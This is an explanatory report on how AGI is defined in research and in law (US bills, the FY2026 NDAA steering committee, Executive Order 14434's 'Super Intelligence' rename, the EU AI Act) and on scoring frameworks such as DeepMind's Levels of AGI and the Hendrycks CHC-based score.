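# How governments define artificial general intelligence and assess progress toward it

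## What does artificial general intelligence mean, and what do governments want to know about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Sources differ on which tasks count, which people the AI is compared with, and how reliably it must perform. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI, and legislators, ministries and government testing bodies increasingly have to judge how near it is. Their answer depends heavily on the definition they use, because the same system can count as AGI under one published definition and fall well short under another.

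### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Mark Gubrud (1997) argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race between roughly equal powers. Gubrud defined AGI as AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", reasons with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. The test was whether a machine, conscious or not, could replace a human brain in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

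The phrase became popular by another route, which began around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls emailing friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel objected to "Real AI" because narrow AI is also real AI. Another option, "Strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel did not think "Artificial General Intelligence" was especially good either. No real system is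 good at everything, so "general" is always a matter of degree, and nobody has a very clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a criticism of AI research in the late 1990s, when some researchers thought their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks. The best-known example was Deep Blue, the chess system that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into serious and frivolous, although much of the supposedly frivolous work on games later proved useful.

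The meaning of AGI has changed since then. Robots continued to struggle with physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI gradually stopped including such tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Four families of definition

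*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions of AGI now in use. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the RAND researchers directed and checked it. Most of the definitions fall into four families, which differ in what an observer would have to see before announcing that AGI exists.

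Economic definitions of AGI are based on work. Probably the best-known definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) ask which humans the systems should be compared with, since it could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of everybody. OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the economic test. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI had published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI.

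Cognitive definitions concern mental abilities, not the labour market. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. They deliberately leave out physical skills. The comparison is with one educated person, so a system need not have the combined expertise of a whole profession. They also do not count economic value, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful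 way". That may well be true, but a government that wants to know whether machines can stand in for its citizens still has a reason to compare AI with humans.

A third approach defines AGI by its effects on the world rather than by the machine's abilities. The standard example is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often express this as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. *AGI*, a short primer from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two other tests based on effects: world economic growth of 10%, and $100 billion in profits. These two tests are very different, since a company could conceivably earn $100 billion from a popular product while the wider economy carried on much as before.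 Fletcher and Khan also doubt that anyone could say clearly how much of the profit the AI itself had generated.

Research-based definitions set the milestone at a system that can do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. If AI did that work, each generation could speed up development of the next, and progress might become much faster than institutions expect. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a system "Recursive AI" and distinguish it from AGI because it could come earlier or later, while Sarma and colleagues include it among the definitions of AGI.

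### One system, four verdicts

An invented example shows how differently these families of definitions can classify the same system. Suppose a company builds Ledger, a system that a dozen firms use for office work such as accounts, contracts, software and translation. Given a written brief and the relevant files, Ledger works unsupervised and returns better results than an experienced employee. In the company's home country, jobs of this kind account for 55% of wages but 40% of workers. Ledger retains nothing between assignments, so clients attach the full history of a case every time. It writes code for AI experiments, but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

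Ledger is AGI under OpenAI's charter if "most" work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. It fails the cognitive definition, however good its contracts are, because it cannot store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". Ledger also fails the research-based test, because people still choose the experiments, and the effect-based test, because a dozen client firms are too few to affect national growth. It would pass the effect-based test without any change to its software if its maker sold it to everyone and the economy boomed.

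The example makes the economic definition look a little too easy to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that attached files can replace memory when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context, so a real Ledger might fail at more office work than this one does. Real systems also meet some definitions and not others. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against published definitions: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a full psychological profile or efficiency at learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions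 and did the scoring alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise.

Some of the disagreement is about dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gaps can be long, as when electricity took two to four decades to measurably raise factory productivity in the United States. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past delays are a weak guide to how long a government would have between a laboratory result and its consequences.

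### Neighbouring terms and benchmarks

Official documents often use other terms beside AGI or in place of it. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks but need not match human abilities. It is a core category of the European Union's AI Act. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and the UK government organised its 2023 AI Safety Summit around it. The term is relative, so a model stops being frontier AI when better models appear, and some models will count as frontier AI whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

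Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written in September 2026 after OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks many people who now use the term AGI mean superintelligence. A system's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. If generality alone is enough, AGI arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Most of the definitions above require both generality and a human level of skill.

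Much of the evidence in these arguments comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The bar exam can serve as a benchmark, with every model getting the same questions and the same marking. Benchmarks appeal to officials because they give a numerical result, such as a percentage score on the exam.

Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. When a person passes the bar exam, an employer can reasonably infer other abilities that the exam did not cover. Mitchell warns that this inference is much weaker for a machine, which may be reproducing material from its training data. Fletcher and Khan add that benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified problems, while people often show their intelligence where goals conflict and information is missing. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two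 years of release, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A high score is good evidence of how well a system does the tasks in the test, but concluding that the system is AGI takes a further argument, which has to start from a definition of AGI.

### What officials need an assessment for

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of AI terminology from the Institute for Law & AI, advises against looking for one best definition of AI and suggests asking what the definition is for. The same advice works for AGI. Governments have three main uses for an assessment of progress toward AGI: early warning, deciding whom a rule covers, and deciding what to fund.

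An indicator used for early warning has to appear before the harm does. This nearly rules out effect-based definitions, which can identify AGI only after the economy has changed. AGI itself may be too late a signal because, as Sarma and colleagues stress, systems that fall short of every definition could still be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research. They recommend concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. A security official would want to hear about Ledger's experiment code even though Ledger fails the research-based test. Speed matters more than precision here, since a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than a review. The definition still affects the advice that officials get. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined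 AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A legal rule needs a much firmer definition. The developer, the regulator and eventually a judge should all reach the same answer when they apply it to the same system, preferably before the product goes on sale. A statutory definition determines what the law covers and what powers the enforcing agency has. In many countries, courts also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what AI researchers meant. Lawyers would argue over Ledger's wage-bill problem for years. Pei Wang, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, thinks a regulation that fits every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

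Lawmakers can instead use a measurable proxy, such as a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation used in training above which a duty applies. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds comparatively easy to administer but crude, because the same amount of computation can produce quite different abilities and firms can arrange to stay under the threshold. Proxies also become outdated as technology improves. The Institute for Law & AI cites the US export controls of the 1990s, which initially defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because ordinary chips kept improving, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

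Science agencies deciding what to fund need to know which abilities an AI system lacks. An agency could plan a research programme around the finding that Ledger writes excellent software but stores no memories, whereas a bare verdict on whether Ledger is AGI would be of little help. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a system's full profile of abilities along with its total score. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever officials believe about when AGI will arrive, but they want agencies such as the US National Science Foundation to pay for better forecasting and independent testing.

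The choice of definition can also affect public spending. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI can reorder public research priorities. The definition of AI already has a similar effect. The Institute for Law & AI cites work by Murdick and others, which found that the definition of AI research affects the metrics analysts use to judge which country is ahead. A ministry that funds a national programme to catch up with a rival may therefore be responding partly to a choice of definition.

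## How do laws and official documents define AGI?

Few laws mention AGI, and hardly any define it. The fullest attempts come from the United States, where members of Congress have proposed competing definitions for the Pentagon to use. However, the provision Congress enacted in 2025 leaves the term undefined. Since September 2026, the White House has called all AI "Super Intelligence", which makes official American usage harder to follow. The European Union instead wrote rules for general-purpose AI, which it defines without comparison to humans.

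### A Senate bill with a definition

In July 2025, US Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as AI systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", in contrast to narrow AI "designed for specific tasks in defined domains".

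This is a cognitive definition. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Rounds does not specify which human or which tasks he means, and the bill includes no method for deciding whether a system qualifies.

The wording was probably good enough for the bill's purpose. The committee would have studied the technologies that might lead to AGI, tracked the progress of US adversaries, and written a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI and defend against it. The bill would have given developers no new duties, and no penalty depended on whether a system was AGI, so an overly broad definition would have wasted only a little of some senior officers' time.

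### Section 1535: a committee on AGI, without a definition

Congress took up the idea in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defence policy each year. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a very similar body called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that helped shape both the Senate and House drafts, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the final version combines ideas from the two.

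Section 1535 keeps much of Rounds's wording, including the deadlines and most of the list of technologies to study, but omits the definition of AGI. S. 2604 had defined "artificial general intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", and uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it.

The lack of a definition matters more for some of the committee's duties than for others. Its first duty is to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. This category is defined mainly relative to current technology, and AGI is only an example of what might fall into it, so the committee can plan for the next generation of models without settling whether any of them is AGI. The committee needs a definition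 more when it assesses adversaries, because it has to look at "any pursuit or development" of AGI by them. Two intelligence analysts with different definitions could agree about everything a Chinese laboratory does and still disagree about whether it is pursuing AGI.

Two other duties concern "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", a different category from AGI. General-purpose AI already exists, so the statute's wording requires the committee to consider how models like today's would affect commanders in the field. *The NDAA* (2026), by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, summarises the subject of these duties as "advanced AI or AGI". Under that paraphrase, the committee could ignore those models and consider only the most advanced systems. Jon Harper's DefenseScoop article, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*,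 also describes the provision's subject differently, using a definition from IBM that requires AI to match or exceed people "across any task", a much higher bar than the "most" in Rounds's bill.

#### Members, duties and deadlines

The law names 13 officials as members of the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-highest military officer, lead it jointly. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add people from defence innovation centres and other parts of the department. Most of the 13 have real influence over budgets and military plans, but their posts do not require much knowledge of AI.

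They must set policy, watch adversaries, forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. The enacted version puts more weight on control than S. 2604 did. Rounds asked in his bill about new ways to fund AGI, such as loan guarantees. Congress dropped those examples and added an assessment of whether people could override an AI system through technical or other means.

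The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to create it and must convene it at least every three months. Basumallik and colleagues reported that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set it up or held a first meeting. This is weak evidence of inaction, since the act does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress also gave it no staff or budget of its own, so they worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who may satisfy the formal requirements and postpone the hard disagreements. The choice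 of an AGI definition could easily be one of those.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the Pentagon for a briefing within 60 days, in a letter that his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks mentions "so-called artificial general intelligence" once in his proposed questions, and an analyst could start work on most of them without first defining AGI. For example, he asks what the Pentagon estimates the gap to be between American and Chinese models in performance and training computation, and whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one side a lasting lead.

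Another difficulty is that the Pentagon is supposed to report on the route to AGI before it has an agreed way of judging its current systems. Section 1533 of the same act orders a separate Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department already uses, but that framework is due in June 2027, more than four months after the steering committee's report. The team then has until 1 January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems, by which time the steering committee will no longer exist.

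### What "potential", "most" and "all" change

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, had already published a stricter definition than Rounds's in its 2024 annual report, which also proposed a large government AGI programme. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered another definition in the US House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the following year's defence act. The definitions differ on almost every point that would matter in a test.

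| Text | Compared with | How broad | Must the ability already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 (2025) | "human intelligence" | "most cognitive tasks" | No, "potential" is enough |
| Review Commission (2024) | "human capabilities", then "the sharpest human minds" | "all cognitive domains", then "every task" | Yes for the first part; the second uses "would surpass" |
| Harrigan amendment (2026) | "human expert performance" | "a wide variety of domains", with a list | Yes |

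The scope of the definition in S. 2604 depends heavily on the meaning of "potential". On a narrow reading, Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system that outperforms experienced employees but cannot store new memories, has the potential to match people if it already has the necessary abilities and testers have failed to bring them out. A looser reading would also count abilities that engineers could add, such as a memory component. On the loosest reading, almost any language model qualifies if one believes that larger models of the same kind will eventually reach human level. No test could refute that claim, because a failure would show only that the system has not reached human level yet.

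Sanders and Casar's summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* contains a tighter version of the same idea, covering a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities. What counts as "easily" is still open to argument, but an engineer could test it by trying the modification. Oddly, the bill's bar for superintelligence includes matching human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is roughly the bar Rounds set for AGI.

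Even if "potential" were removed from S. 2604, "most" would still be a problem because somebody would have to count tasks. Suppose an examiner lists ten tasks and a system succeeds at six, including translation, bookkeeping and writing software, so it can do most of them. One of its four failures is "remembering clients", which a second examiner splits into remembering their names, their preferences and their past complaints. The list now has twelve tasks and the system still succeeds at six, so it can no longer do most of them, even though neither the system nor the work has changed. Weighting tasks by importance might help, but the examiners would have to agree on which tasks matter more, and the bill gives no guidance on that.

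The word "all" in the Commission's definition avoids the counting problem, since splitting a task makes no difference if the system has to do every part. But no finite set of tests can show that a system meets the definition, because someone can always propose a task that the examiners missed. A single clear failure is enough to show that a system does not meet it, and Ledger fails immediately on memory. The definition is a poor basis for early warning because a system could surpass every living scientist and still fail to meet it because it could not follow the plot of a film.

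The Commission's wording also sets two different standards. It first requires AI to be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then says that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes something close to superintelligence. A system that only matched the world's best mathematicians would meet the first standard in mathematics but not the second.

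Any system that fully met the Commission's definition would also meet the one in Rounds's Senate bill, but a system could meet the bill's definition and still be far from meeting the Commission's. An official who read that a rival was close to AGI would therefore need to know which definition was being used, because the sensible response might be quite different for each.

Harrigan's definition is hard to place between these two. It requires expert-level performance in a wide variety of domains, "including" weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. These domains make sense for a defence ministry, but it is less clear whether a system must be expert in all of them. If it must, a version of Ledger that performed better in most areas would still not be AGI if its maker had deliberately removed its knowledge of pathogens and explosives for safety. Lawyers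 would more often read "including" as introducing examples, in which case the definition depends on "wide variety", for which the amendment gives no minimum.

A better proposal earlier in the amendment would have the Pentagon maintain its own internal definitions of several "tiers" of AGI. The definitions would describe the abilities that matter most for national security and guide intelligence gathering, purchasing and strategy. An analyst could then report that a system had reached a higher tier in cyberattack than in biological research, and officials could revise the tiers without waiting for Congress. The drawback is that companies and the public might never see the definitions, which would matter if the Pentagon started to base contracts on them.

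### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, while Congress was arguing over AGI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

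The order defines Super Intelligence as anything covered by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, and adds no new test of ability. That definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, describes a machine-based system that can, given objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about their surroundings, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

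This definition does not compare systems with humans. It covers an email filter that predicts which messages are spam and a program that recommends films, so the federal government's term for both is now Super Intelligence. The order's stated reasons concern the rapidly growing abilities of the most advanced systems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its claim that these increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The definition does not support reading that passage as a declaration by the US government that superintelligence is arriving, though someone who saw only the passage could reasonably read it that way.

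The steering committee's law takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a different statute, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. That older definition lists several alternatives, including systems "designed to think or act like a human". The two definitions overlap heavily but are not the same. If the committee's January report follows the order, it will presumably use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general and discuss AGI as one advanced form of it. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something more advanced than AGI.

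#### The missing statutory definition

The order also requires Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence within 60 days. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the proposal must also address possible changes to references to AI in existing laws. The deadline was 28 November. No draft seems to have been made public by early December, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition. However, Kratsios must submit the proposal to the President, so it may exist but not have been seen outside the government.

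The content of the new definition could matter more than the change of name. If Kratsios proposes the old definition under a new label, the scope of federal law would stay the same. Wiley Rein expects any new definition to affect laws such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, as well as the legal authority for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with a term that covered only very capable systems, some ordinary AI research might no longer be covered. Congress would have to pass the change, and it has shown little sign so far of wanting to.

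#### Resistance and mixed usage

On 23 September, after Trump had begun to promote the name but before the order, Croxton (2026) objected in *'Super Intelligence'* that it was already a term of art. Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded to the order with his own, which keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new name either, except for a frontier language model close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was defending the older meaning of the term, which describes how capable a system is.

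Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, with its existing programmes unchanged. Its head is one of the 13 named members of the AGI steering committee. The Treasury and the departments of State, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs have retitled their chief AI officers as chief SI officers.

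Elsewhere the two terms appear together. Giella found that a State Department page described its Pax Silica programme as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log kept by the tracking site Inside the Suits, records that on 2 October the government's AI website, AI.gov, used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI".

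Some of this inconsistency is normal for a large bureaucracy, and the order sets no deadline for agencies to finish. The White House has made the record harder to follow by applying the name retroactively. Its fact sheet for the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order introduced the name, but leaves America's AI Action Plan with its old title. Anyone who later searches federal documents to find out when the government started to take superintelligence seriously will see a sudden jump in the term's use in autumn 2026, which may not reflect any change in what AI systems could do.

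Dickey thinks the practical problem for companies is managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in others. An American firm may see "Super Intelligence" (SI) in a federal document and "AI" in a state law or a customer's contract. For anyone assessing progress toward AGI, it is safest to read "Super Intelligence" in a federal document as "AI" unless the text ties the term to a particular ability.

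### The European Union's general-purpose AI model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define AGI. Its central category for the models behind products such as ChatGPT is the "general-purpose AI model", a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition does not compare models with humans, so regulators need not choose between an average adult and a leading expert as the benchmark. Because it refers to "a wide range" of tasks rather than "most" tasks, they also need not list every task and work out what share a model can perform.

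The definition still leaves it unclear whether a particular model counts. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published guidelines with a rough test. A model will normally count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions. Its training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

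A developer can estimate the first part in advance using a common rule of thumb, which the guidelines also include. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² operations, or 1.2 × 10²³. That is just above the threshold, so the model would qualify if it produces text. Halving the training data would reduce the total to 6 × 10²², below the threshold.

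The guidelines include the second condition because a large amount of computation does not make a model general. In their example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, because it does one narrow job. Models that only play chess or predict the weather are excluded for the same reason. Language is a better sign of generality because a model that can use it can usually do many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing code.

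In exceptional cases, a model that passes both parts of the test may lack generality, and a model below the threshold may have it. The guidelines are the European Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts, so the Act's vaguer wording prevails in a dispute. Still, an engineer with the training records could apply this test in an afternoon, which no one could do with the American definitions of AGI.

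The test is easy to apply partly because it sets a low bar. The model inside Ledger would almost certainly count as general-purpose, with or without a memory, and so would many models that are plainly worse than people at most office work. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a model is near AGI. The Act uses a higher compute threshold to identify the most powerful models separately, and it attaches extra duties to them.

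The definition in European law also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This suits a law about products, but it means that a model could meet even the US-China Commission's definition of AGI and still not count as a general-purpose AI model, as long as its developer used it only for research.

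## How have researchers tried to turn AGI into a score?

None of the American definitions of AGI includes a method for deciding whether a system meets it. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2023, starting with Google DeepMind's scale of levels. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues attached a percentage score to their cognitive definition, and in 2026 DeepMind proposed testing AI systems against a large sample of people. All of these proposals compare machines with humans, but they differ in which humans they use and in whether excellence in one ability can make up for failure in another.

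### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and favours a series of stages over a single threshold. With a single threshold, officials have nothing to report until a system crosses it. The stages resemble the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators discuss a car that drives itself on motorways without first agreeing whether it is truly autonomous.

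The framework rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. It also has a level 0, below the five levels in the table, for ordinary software.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
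| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made it an "Emerging AGI" overall.

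This arrangement can accommodate definitions that otherwise contradict each other. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level, while Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level and many other definitions at Competent. A minister who hears that AGI has arrived can therefore ask which level the speaker means.

The levels describe what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because legal and social obstacles might delay the use of a capable system for years. Autonomy has its own six-step scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make the higher steps possible, but people still choose which step to use. A hospital that used an Expert-level system only to answer doctors' questions would run very different risks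 from one that let the same system treat patients unsupervised.

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark for their framework, and they left open which tasks should count toward generality and how many a system must pass. Their levels require a given performance on "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be "a very high percentage", so a system that succeeded at 60% of the tasks might or might not qualify. The word "most" is similarly unclear in Rounds's Senate bill. Morris and colleagues expected testers to keep adding new tasks. They also considered borrowing tests from human psychology, but warned that many of these might not be valid for computers.

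### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory grew out of a century of giving people mental tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know more general facts, so psychologists treat both as signs of one broad ability, acquired knowledge. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as this one below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

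The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows a typical task for each domain and the points two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
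| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
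| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction (working out the rule behind a pattern) 4, understanding what other people know or believe 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out the sorting rule from being told whether each move is right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. In memory retrieval, both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. One sample question asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

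GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but the gains were uneven. A third of the increase came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Mathematics and reasoning added another 13 points, and long-term memory added none.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam. A grader picks the best tests available at the time and judges whether the system can do what the description requires. This makes it harder for companies to raise their scores by training models on the questions, and the definition can outlast any particular benchmark. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can reach different totals for the same system, which makes the score a poor basis for a legal rule.

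A score of 100% also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, so an excellent lawyer who had forgotten calculus would lose 2 points.

Nobody seems to have published a total for any 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original figures. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so an official who quotes its 57% score at the end of 2026 is describing technology that is more than a year old.

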